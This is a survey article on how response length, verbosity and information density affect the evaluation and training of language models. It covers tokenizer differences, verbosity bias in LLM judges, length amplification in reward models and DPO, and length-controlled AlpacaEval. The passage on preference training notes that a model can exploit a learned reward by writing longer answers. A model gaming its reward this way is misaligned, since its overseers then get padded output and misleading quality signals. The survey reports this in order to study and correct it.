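# Response length, verbosity and information density as measures of language model quality

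## Length, verbosity and density: what is being measured

Large language models differ widely in how much text they write. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, gave 76 chatbot models 304 prompts that need only a short answer. The amount of surplus text in a typical answer varied by an order of magnitude between models. How this relates to a model's quality is less obvious, because extra text may be informative or it may be filler. The people and programs that grade answers also tend to favour the longer one even when the extra text adds nothing, a tendency researchers call verbosity bias.

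Response length is the size of the answer the user sees. Verbosity is length beyond what the request needs. Information density is the amount of information per unit of text, and it depends on how information is counted.

Unneeded text wastes time and money even when every word is true. A hundred unneeded words take about 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Developers also pay for output by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, one of the company's strongest models, at $40 per million output tokens, so 150 unneeded tokens in each of a million answers cost $6,000. Also, if graders like long answers, a wordy model can rank above a better one.

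### Characters, words and tokens

Language models read and write tokens rather than letters. Tokens are chunks of text, each assigned a number by a program called a tokenizer. *Tokens*, a beginner's lesson from Anthropic, uses the sentence "The tokenizer rocks.", which has 20 characters and three words. A typical tokenizer splits it into five tokens: "The", "token", "izer", "rocks" and the full stop. To build the list of allowed chunks, developers typically start with small pieces and keep merging pairs that often occur together until the list reaches the size they want. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several. A model learns the meaning of its own tokens during training and cannot switch to another set afterwards, so token counts for models from different developers are usually in different units.

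The amount of text in a token depends on the tokenizer. Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026), in *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, ran ten tokenizers over eight kinds of text and calculated the number of characters per token. The results differed by roughly 20 to 50 per cent between the extremes on ordinary material such as essays, web pages and code, and by 100 per cent on emoji and strings of digits. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes four tokens under one tokenizer and nine under another. The popular rule of thumb that a token is three quarters of a word is also unreliable. Claude and Gemini tokens cover more than that on the 5,000 most common English words, while DeepSeek and Mistral tokens average closer to 0.6 of a word on the 10,000 most common. The differences can be much larger in other languages. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), a proposal for metering AI services, reports that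 the token count for identical text varies across tokenizers by a factor of 1.22 in English and more than five in Tamil and Khmer.

Gaps of this size can reverse a ranking by length. Suppose model A writes 1,200 characters and its tokenizer averages 4.8 characters per token, which makes 250 tokens. Model B writes 1,100 characters at 4.0 per token, which makes 275. A's answer has more characters, but B's has more of the tokens used for billing. Either answer could have more words, depending on the average word length in each.

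The size of a token can change even within one family of models. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Token counting*, the same prompt produces roughly 30 per cent more tokens under the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 than under the earlier one. If an old and a new Claude model were compared by token count, the new model's answers would therefore appear longer by about that much even if the text were identical.

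*OckBench* (2025), a test of how efficiently models reason, however, counted one model's complete output with the tokenizers of several mainstream models and found that the totals differed by at most 10 per cent. This check covers only one model's output on one benchmark, so it does not overturn the wider survey. It does suggest that tokenizers might fully explain a difference of 10 or 30 per cent between two models' token counts, but not a difference of several times.

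Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that a text's token count, unlike its byte count, depends on the tokenizer. Any measure divided by token count therefore varies with the tokenizer too, including claims per token, the number of distinct checkable statements in an answer divided by its length in tokens. An answer with 12 claims scores 0.060 if one tokenizer splits it into 200 tokens and 0.046 if another splits it into 260. For this reason, Borisov and colleagues measured surplus text in characters, excluding the marks that produce headings and bold type.

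### The answer and the reasoning before it

Many current models generate a long stretch of text, made up of reasoning tokens, to work through a problem before they begin the answer. Users often never see this text. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that the company hides these tokens but charges for them as output, and that a single request may produce anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. In the guide's sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, which left 162 for everything else.

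The total text the model generated here is therefore seven times as long as the visible answer. A model can give a short answer after generating a lot of text that the reader doesn't see. Reading time depends on the visible answer and cost depends on the total, so a comparison that mixes the two will mislead. From here on, response length always means the length of the visible answer.

### How graders score an answer

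Four methods are common, and length enters each of them differently.

In a pairwise comparison, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing applications, notes that human graders often agree more when they choose between two answers than when they give marks, because choosing is simpler. The drawback is that length is one of the first things anyone notices about two texts side by side. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists known faults of pairwise LLM judges, including that they reward length unless someone explicitly controls for it.

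A grader can also mark each answer alone, say from 1 to 10, but may not notice what is missing without another answer to compare it with. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) put 40 questions to several models, with and without a trivial rule such as a ban on commas. The rule made most answers much shorter. When an LLM judge marked the answers of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time, the rules lowered the marks by 3.5 per cent on average. When the same judge saw the answers in pairs, it rated the restricted ones 23.4 per cent less comprehensive and preferred the ordinary answer 97.5 per cent of the time. The 3.5 and 23.4 per cent drops are not fully comparable, because the single marks averaged four qualities, and comprehensiveness is the one that suffers most when an answer is short.

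Human graders who did not know which answer was which found a 27 per cent drop in comprehensiveness for the same model. Across three models, their marks for information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as their marks for readability and wordiness. These results make it less likely that the pairwise judge was simply rewarding length, so marks given to single answers probably did miss a real loss. A win rate is also limited, because it measures how often an answer wins but not by how much.

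Rubric scoring replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, each worth points, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) examined HealthBench, a test of medical chat with 5,000 cases and 48,562 criteria, some of which subtract points. Padding earns no points under a good rubric, but a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and the extra length loses no points unless the rubric includes penalties. Judges can also be biased even when the criteria are fixed. Pombal and colleagues found that when an answer failed a criterion, some LLM judges were over 50 per cent more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written the answer themselves.

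The last method is to split an answer into claims, single statements that could be true or false, and check each against a reference. It is the only one of the four that counts what an answer contains, so it is the natural starting point for measuring density.

### Training on preferences and training on checks

Developers also train models on the grades used to rank finished ones, so a model can learn a bias in the grades.

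Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People compare pairs of answers. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score r, so that the scores reproduce the choices people made. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

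Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of zero has no special meaning. In the final step, the developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

The formula has no term for quality. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes the answers people chose from the ones they rejected, so if people tended to choose the longer answer, r can rise with length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical manual on this kind of training, warns that a learned reward is only an approximation, with flaws that a model can find during training. If r rises with length, the model can easily find that writing more increases its reward.

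For some tasks, a program can do the grading instead, by comparing the final answer to an arithmetic problem with the known result or by running code against tests. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes this as replacing the reward model with a function that returns 1 if the answer equals the correct one and 0 otherwise. The check takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it only works for tasks with a checkable answer, which most open-ended requests for help or advice do not have.

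A program that checks only the final number gives a terse solution and a rambling one the same reward, so it does not directly encourage short or long answers. A reward model trained on preferences also scores the prose around the number, so its reward can depend on length. If a chatbot is long-winded in conversation, its preference training is the first thing to check.

### One question, three answers

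Suppose someone asks which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere. One model answers "Nitrogen." Another writes:

> Great question! The gas that makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere is nitrogen. Many people find this surprising, but nitrogen really is the most common gas in the air around us. So, to answer your question, the gas you are looking for is nitrogen.

A third writes:

> Nitrogen makes up about 78 per cent of dry air by volume. Oxygen comes second with 21 per cent and argon third with just under 1 per cent. Nitrogen gas reacts with little at ordinary temperatures because a strong triple bond holds its two atoms together.

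The two paragraphs are the same length, at 45 words and 250 characters each. The padded one makes one claim, or two if "many people find this surprising" counts. The other makes five to eight, depending on how finely one divides it.

The two paragraphs are also equally verbose for a quiz player who wanted one word. Borisov and colleagues define verbosity against the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient, and both paragraphs are 241 characters longer than that. In their own example, three recent models were asked to name the largest planet and added true facts about Jupiter's size, all of which count as surplus because the question asked only for a name. If a student had asked for an introduction to the composition of the air, the one-word answer would be useless and the third would be rather short. The right length depends on the request, so verbosity cannot be measured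 from the answer alone.

Density distinguishes between the paragraphs, but the densest of the three answers is "Nitrogen", which makes one claim in one word. A model trained only to maximize density would produce answers with very little information.

Length can also be a poor guide to content in real model answers. In the experiment with trivial rules, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues took 192 pairs of answers from three small models and had an LLM list the claims in each ordinary answer and check which survived in the restricted version. Overall, the restricted answers kept about half the claims and about half the length, so length was a fair guide to content on average. But the answers of one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, became unusually dense per word and still lost 62 per cent of the claims. When the rule banned bullet points and lists, answers kept 89 per cent of their length but only 58 per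 cent of their claims.

Density needs its own measurement, but it is still unclear whether anyone can measure it reliably, because the number of claims depends on who splits the text into claims and the number of tokens depends on the tokenizer. A model that says the same thing in half the space may be more capable and better at choosing what to leave out, or its developer may have trained it to write in a shorter style.

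## Why judges and reward models favour longer answers

A judge may pick the longer of two answers because of its length or because it is better. Longer answers often are better, so researchers can't tell which reason applies from how often they win. Researchers therefore look for pairs in which they already know how much the extra text improves the answer.

### Ways to measure the bias

One design pads an answer without adding content and asks the judge to compare the result with the original. A simple score over many such pairs is

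b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer)

A judge's length preference can be measured as the share of pairs in which it picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter, giving a score from −1 to 1. A judge that picks the longer answer in 60 per cent of pairs, picks the shorter in 20 per cent and calls the rest ties scores 0.40. Zero is not necessarily the ideal score, because a good editor would mark down a longer answer that was padded.

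In a truncation test, the researcher cuts the end off a complete answer, so the longer version is better and a judge should choose it. These pairs can't reveal verbosity bias on their own, because a judge that favours length and a judge that favours completeness will both choose the full answer. They do detect a judge that fails to distinguish the two versions, or one that favours brevity too much.

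It is also possible to avoid doctored text altogether. Researchers can take ordinary pairs in which people have chosen the better answer and check whether the judge does worse when that answer is the shorter one. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, write this as

LB = Acc(better answer is longer) − Acc(better answer is shorter)

where Acc is the judge's rate of agreement with people. A judge that agrees with people on 85 per cent of the pairs where they chose the longer answer, and on 55 per cent of the others, has a length bias of 0.30. The formula treats human choices as the truth, so it misses any bias that people and the judge share. A judge that tossed a coin would also get a perfect zero, so LB means little without the overall accuracy next to it.

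### The first demonstrations

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether model judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 model answers that contained a numbered list, asked GPT-4 to rephrase each list without adding information, and pasted the new list in front of the old one. A list of five items became a list of ten that made every point twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the repetitive version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3 per cent), while GPT-4 did so in two. All three judges called a tie when shown two identical answers, so they were not just choosing at random.

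In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) wanted a more general test than repetition, which is about the easiest kind of padding to spot. They had a small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, one of them for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs. When the difference in word count was large, GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer answer. This alone did not show a bias, because the longer answers might have been better.

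Saito and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges on a public dataset of conversations in which people had picked the more helpful reply. The judges agreed with people much more often when people had chosen the longer reply than when they had chosen the shorter one. The bias score, which measures this gap in accuracy, was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had done well on an earlier test that used repeated lists as padding, so a judge can pass a crude padding test and still be biased on ordinary text. People in this dataset also tended to prefer longer replies, so the scores measure only the judges' bias beyond that human tendency.

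### Five judges, two kinds of pair

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five later judges: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so all five are now old models.

The test used 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual questions and instruction following. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expansion that was supposed to elaborate without adding facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. Another 25 pairs each consisted of a full answer and the same answer cut off at a sentence boundary, at about 40 per cent of its length. The full answers averaged 485 words.

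Soumik also varied the judge's instructions. The plain prompt asked only for a verdict with reasons. A second prompt told the judge to analyse both answers step by step before deciding. The most elaborate prompt added marks on five criteria. Soumik ran it twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and counted a tie if the two runs disagreed.

| Judge | b on padded pairs, plain prompt | b, step-by-step prompt | b, most elaborate prompt | Correct on truncated pairs, plain prompt |
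|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. All five nearly always identified the complete answer in the truncated pairs. GPT-4o and Claude therefore rewarded length when it added content and otherwise mostly ignored it.

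LLM judges don't seem to share a single verbosity bias that a benchmark could estimate once and subtract for every judge. A correction large enough for Llama would make Claude's verdicts unfair to long answers. A single judge's bias can also change with the prompt. GPT-4o went from neutral to +0.26 when the prompt asked it to reason first. None of the prompts reduced the preference for longer answers in all the models.

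Fifty pairs is a small sample, however. A judge choosing at random would score at least as far from zero as Claude's −0.12 nearly half the time, so the evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak. Chance would produce a score as extreme as Flash's +0.24 about one time in eight, and scores as extreme as those of Llama and Gemini Pro less than one time in a hundred. The gap between those last two and Claude is too large to attribute to chance.

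In 16 of the 50 pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test a vote for the longer answer was a vote for the original. The scores are therefore better read as a preference for longer answers when content is similar than as a preference for padding. Four of the five judges responded more to headings and bullet points than to length.

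Models that judge speech have favoured longer answers more consistently. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested such models on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good, and every model significantly preferred the longer recording. This bias barely changed the ranking of systems, because such close pairs made up only about 20 per cent of the data and no system gained more than the others. It could change the ranking on a leaderboard where some models habitually write twice as much as their rivals.

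### Is a preference for more information a bias?

Judges might like long answers because they contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built an account of the win rate on this idea. They assume that the quality Q of an answer, as a grader sees it, has two parts:

Q ∝ D + H

D is desirability, which covers correctness, consistency, lack of toxicity and anything else that does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. A model wins a comparison when its answer has a higher Q than the reference answer. Length is not a separate term and matters only because longer answers usually have a higher H.

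H is measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much a text contains that a reader who already knows the question could not have predicted. Repeating a paragraph makes the text longer without adding entropy. Like a plain count of claims, entropy does not measure whether anything in the text is true.

Their experiments varied one part at a time. GPT-4 answered the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, and judged these answers against its own ordinary ones, so an unchanged answer would win 50 per cent of the time. Some prompts asked for answers that were biased, self-contradictory, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, with entropy held roughly constant. All five kinds won far less than half of their comparisons. Answers pasted three times in a row also won less than half, but by a smaller margin. When the prompt asked only for concise or detailed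 answers, the concise ones won 16 per cent of comparisons and the detailed ones won 66 per cent.

GPT-4 as a judge, then, did not reward just any long text. A further test shows where its taste for length ran out. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the same requests at five lengths:

| Average words | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% |
| 355 | 47.3% |
| 541 | 62.6% |
| 708 | 71.2% |
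| 913 | 67.0% |

Between the shortest and longest sets of answers, the word count rose more than sixfold but the measured entropy rose by only 26 per cent, so entropy per word fell steeply. The judge still favoured longer answers until they passed about 700 words, so it rewarded total information even when the density was low.

The weak point in this account is desirability, which Hu and colleagues define as the probability that a grader accepts the answer but never measure separately from the verdict. If the win rate falls while entropy stays the same, desirability must have fallen, more or less by definition. They also explain the drop at 913 words this way. The split between desirability and entropy describes the results well, but it would be hard for any result to contradict it.

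People also tend to prefer detailed answers. Hu and colleagues asked 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry to make the same comparisons. In their judgements, concise answers had a win rate of 10.8 per cent and detailed ones 61.6 per cent. That gap is 51 points, compared with 50 for GPT-4, so GPT-4 favoured detail no more than they did on this material. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), a tool for analysing evaluations, also showed a strong correlation between length and win rate for both human and LLM graders on the questions of Zheng and colleagues.

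This seems to conflict with Saito and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 favoured longer answers more than people did. The difference may come from which pairs of answers were compared. Detailed answers to open-ended requests usually do contain more that a reader wants, so a judge can agree with people just by preferring detail. Saito and colleagues looked separately at cases where people had preferred the shorter answer, and in those cases the same preference makes the judge disagree with people. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the request was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 preferred a long, redundant discussion while people preferred the shorter answer.

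The extra information in an answer can also be false. Zou and colleagues studied judges that compare answers to questions about images. They had GPT-4o label, without seeing the image, which answer in each pair was more informative, and then applied the accuracy formula above with "more informative" in place of "longer". In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, which the image does not show. One answer says so, and the other invents a name supposedly carved on a bench. The judge picked the answer with the invented name, although the same model correctly replied that the image didn't show a name when it was asked the question directly.

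All the judges in the main comparison were more than 30 points less accurate when the more informative answer was the wrong choice than when it was the right one, and for most the gap was over 50 points. After Zou and colleagues equalised the lengths, GPT-4o's gap on one benchmark shrank from 59 points to 45, so most of it was not due to length. Ordinary benchmarks can hide this weakness. The better judges scored above 65 per cent on a set in which the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32 per cent of cases. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, close to guessing.

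Preferring more information is therefore a bias only when the judge gives credit for information that is false or that the user did not need. Human choices are an imperfect standard for this, because someone comparing two answers for a study may enjoy extra detail that would annoy a user in a hurry. Adjusting a judge to agree with people may also increase its preference for length. In Soumik's experiments, the most elaborate prompt raised Claude's agreement with human graders on 400 ordinary comparisons from 58 to 69.5 per cent, and moved Claude's score on the padded pairs from −0.12 to +0.14.

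### How length gets into training

Reward models and the preference data they learn from also favour longer answers. Hu and colleagues looked at 14 widely used preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also ran ten common reward models on GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

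In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from preference training came from longer answers alone. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three settings. Average answers grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (questions with human preferences), from 203 to 257 on Stack (technical questions with preferences based on upvotes) and from 59 to 94 on RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences).

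"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward inside each bin. Answers in the same bin are about the same length, so an improvement there can't come from longer answers. Dividing the average improvement within bins by the total improvement gives the share of the reward gain that length does not explain. This share was 2 per cent on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack.

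The extreme figures need careful interpretation. On WebGPT, answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length bins allowed a comparison. The share was 15 per cent in a second run that held the model closer to its starting point. On Stack, answers were already near the maximum length before training, so the model had little room to gain reward by writing more.

Singhal and colleagues then threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone, with the formula

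R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and one of half that length earns 0.5. They measured success as the win rate against the model before training, with LLM judges standing in for people. The length reward achieved 56 per cent on WebGPT, 59 on Stack and 64 on RLCD, while the real reward models achieved 58, 58 and 63. A reward that knew nothing about content had done practically as well as one trained on preferences.

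A preference for length among the judges could explain only part of the result. The longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained with the length reward. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving far from the starting model matters. Repetitive filler would look very unlike that model's text, so the easiest way to lengthen an answer may be to write more descriptively. Without the penalty, the length reward did worse in all three settings.

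The preference data favoured longer answers only mildly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference 56 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 60 per cent on Stack and 63 per cent on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same question, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues traced this amplification to what the reward models learned, since length is an easier pattern to pick up than quality. The models stayed unsure about most pairs and became confident mostly on those where the longer answer had won. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually favoured the longer answer.

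Balancing the training pairs by length helped only sometimes. On Stack, it produced answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and these won 57 per cent of comparisons with answers from the standard method. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was barely better than chance.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. This is equivalent to using the reward

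r(y) = β log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where π(y) is the probability the model now gives to answer y, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training, and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that length grows here too. In a set of assistant conversations, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. From these differences of 5 and 8 per cent, the trained models learned to write answers about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data. Lower values of β made them longer still. A term for length in the training formula kept answers much closer to their original length, with no significant change in win rate.

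*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO itself may be part of the cause. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term for each token, so training has more terms to adjust in a longer answer. A modified version of DPO that is less sensitive to length shortened outputs by 10 to 40 per cent and improved results.

Preference training does more than make answers longer. Hu and colleagues tested Tülu 2 models of three sizes before and after DPO. Answers grew by 39 to 45 per cent, and win rates rose by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against reference answers of similar length, win rates still rose by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of win rates have different starting points, but most of the gain does not seem to come from length.

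### Taking length out of the reward

A crude remedy is to subtract a fixed amount of reward for every character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead estimate the bias of each reward model from its own scores. They assume that

r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

where r is the score the model gives, r* is the score it should have given and b is a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate b, they fit a smooth curve through the scores of many answers, so that the curve gives the typical score at each length. They then subtract it.

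Suppose a reward model typically gives 3.5 to answers of 2,000 characters and 2.0 to answers of 1,000. A long answer with a score of 3.8 beats a short one with 2.9. Subtracting the typical score for each length leaves 0.3 for the long answer and 0.9 for the short one, so the short answer, which was unusually good for its length, now ranks higher.

The method needs no new training and processes 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, it raised the average score on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers, by 3.1 points. It also cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02, whereas a fixed penalty lowered it only to 0.21.

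Huang and colleagues also trained models on the corrected scores. With one reward model, ordinary DPO lengthened the answers of Llama 3 8B from 1,967 to 2,404 characters. Calibration reduced this to 1,867 and raised the length-adjusted win rate from 41.8 to 51.4 per cent. The average score on eight standard benchmarks fell from 62.7 to 60.5 after ordinary DPO, but only to 61.9 after the calibrated version, so removing the length bonus limited the damage to other abilities.

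The method assumes that long answers are, on average, no better than short ones. If they are better, the curve includes some real quality, and the method subtracts that too. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that removes only part of the estimated bonus, but someone still has to decide how much of the bonus is deserved.

The right amount presumably depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast a request to explain something "like I'm five", where they expect users to want a fuller answer, with a question about what gives garlic its spice. Their Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation trains a reward model with separate scores for quality and length, and a third component that reads only the request and sets the weight w:

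reward = quality + w(request) × length score

During training, one penalty keeps the quality score from correlating with length and pushes the length score to correlate with length. The model can then weight length heavily for some requests and almost ignore it for others.

Bu and colleagues tested this method on the WebGPT data, splitting the answer pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" groups based on the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, one trained on length-balanced data, and Odin, an earlier method that also separates quality from length but ignores length for every request.

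| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors on length-neutral pairs | Errors on length-sensitive pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two uniform corrections fixed many errors on length-neutral pairs but created about as many or more on the others, so overall accuracy fell. The adaptive model improved less on the neutral pairs but avoided most of the loss on the others. Overall, it beat the ordinary reward model by only one point.

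The effect on trained models was clearer. A model trained with the ordinary reward wrote 261 tokens on average, and one trained with the adaptive reward wrote 228. GPT-4o judged the adaptive model's answer better in 37 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary model's better in 28 per cent; the rest were ties. Odin's answers averaged 206 tokens but lost slightly more often than they won.

These tests don't directly show that the model distinguishes requests that call for long answers, because the two groups of pairs are defined by answer length, not the wording of the requests. Better evidence comes from discussions in four Reddit communities, including ones about baking and legal advice. The adaptive model's reliance on length varied across the communities roughly as human ratings did, while the ordinary model relied heavily on length in all four.

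## Length-controlled win rates: the AlpacaEval regression

The methods described so far correct a reward before it trains a model. Someone who runs a leaderboard with an LLM judge usually can't retrain the judge and can only correct its verdicts. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction of this kind.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. The tested model and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction. In the second version of the benchmark, the first preview release of GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. The judge receives the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

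AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length, because the people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. After the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models gained more from long answers than they probably would have with human judges. Dubois and colleagues therefore asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

### The formula

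They answer with a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from several influences. With the baseline fixed, it comes down to

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψ · γ)

where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), the same curve that reward models use, so a total of zero means 50 per cent.

The model term, θ, is the tested model's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline. It is the same for every instruction.

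In the length term, d is the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. Dividing by s puts the differences for all models on one scale. The function tanh flattens towards 1 for large positive numbers and −1 for large negative ones, so the first few hundred extra characters have more effect than the next few hundred. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on the tested model vary with length.

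The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than others. If GPT-4 Turbo is unusually good at coding, most challengers will lose on the coding instructions, and γ measures this effect for each instruction. ψ measures how closely the tested model follows this pattern. Including the term makes the other estimates more precise.

The fitting happens in two stages. First, a joint regression over all the models on the leaderboard estimates γ for each instruction, with ψ fixed at 1. A separate regression for each model then keeps those γ values fixed and estimates the model's θ, φ and ψ. A leaderboard of 128 models needs 1,189 parameters, estimated from about 103,000 comparisons. Because each model has its own second regression, adding a model leaves the old scores unchanged.

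To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average what remains:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over instructions of logistic(θ + ψ · γ)

Suppose that for one instruction the model term is −0.2, the length coefficient is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero, and the tested answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The total is 0.41, which gives a win probability of 60 per cent. Removing the length term leaves −0.2, which gives a corrected probability of 45 per cent. In the regression, the length term therefore accounts for the judge's preference for this answer. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the raw probability would rise only to 64 per cent, and the corrected one would still be 45 per cent.

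The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. A model compared with itself scores 50 per cent, and swapping the model and the baseline turns 40 per cent into 60. The regression can also control for other suspected biases, such as a preference for lists, by adding a term for each.

### Effects on the leaderboard

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. Each cell below shows the win rate with the concise prompt, the win rate with the verbose prompt, and the change in percentage points.

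| Model | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 to 64.3 (+41.4) | 41.9 to 51.6 (+9.7) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 to 24.6 (+10.9) | 23.0 to 23.2 (+0.2) |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 to 23.2 (+13.8) | 21.6 to 33.8 (+12.2) |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 to 24.4 (+15.2) | 18.2 to 30.3 (+12.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 to 12.8 (+5.4) | 15.8 to 22.0 (+6.2) |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 to 2.9 (+0.9) | 4.5 to 6.8 (+2.3) |

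The length correction reduced the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rates across prompts from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's range almost disappeared. Relative to the size of the scores, the average spread across prompts fell from about 25 per cent to 10 per cent. In percentage points, the effect was less consistent across models. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by switching from the concise prompt to the verbose one, compared with 15 before the correction, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's range grew slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2.

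There are two plausible reasons. The first is that the verbose answers may really have been better. The second is that the regression treats each prompted version as a separate model, so it uses only the variation in length between instructions within that version. If the prompt lengthens every answer by a similar amount, the regression can assign part of the benefit to the model term, and the correction doesn't remove it.

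Later work found that length limits could still change the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey length limits. As the limits varied, the same model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23 to 29 per cent.

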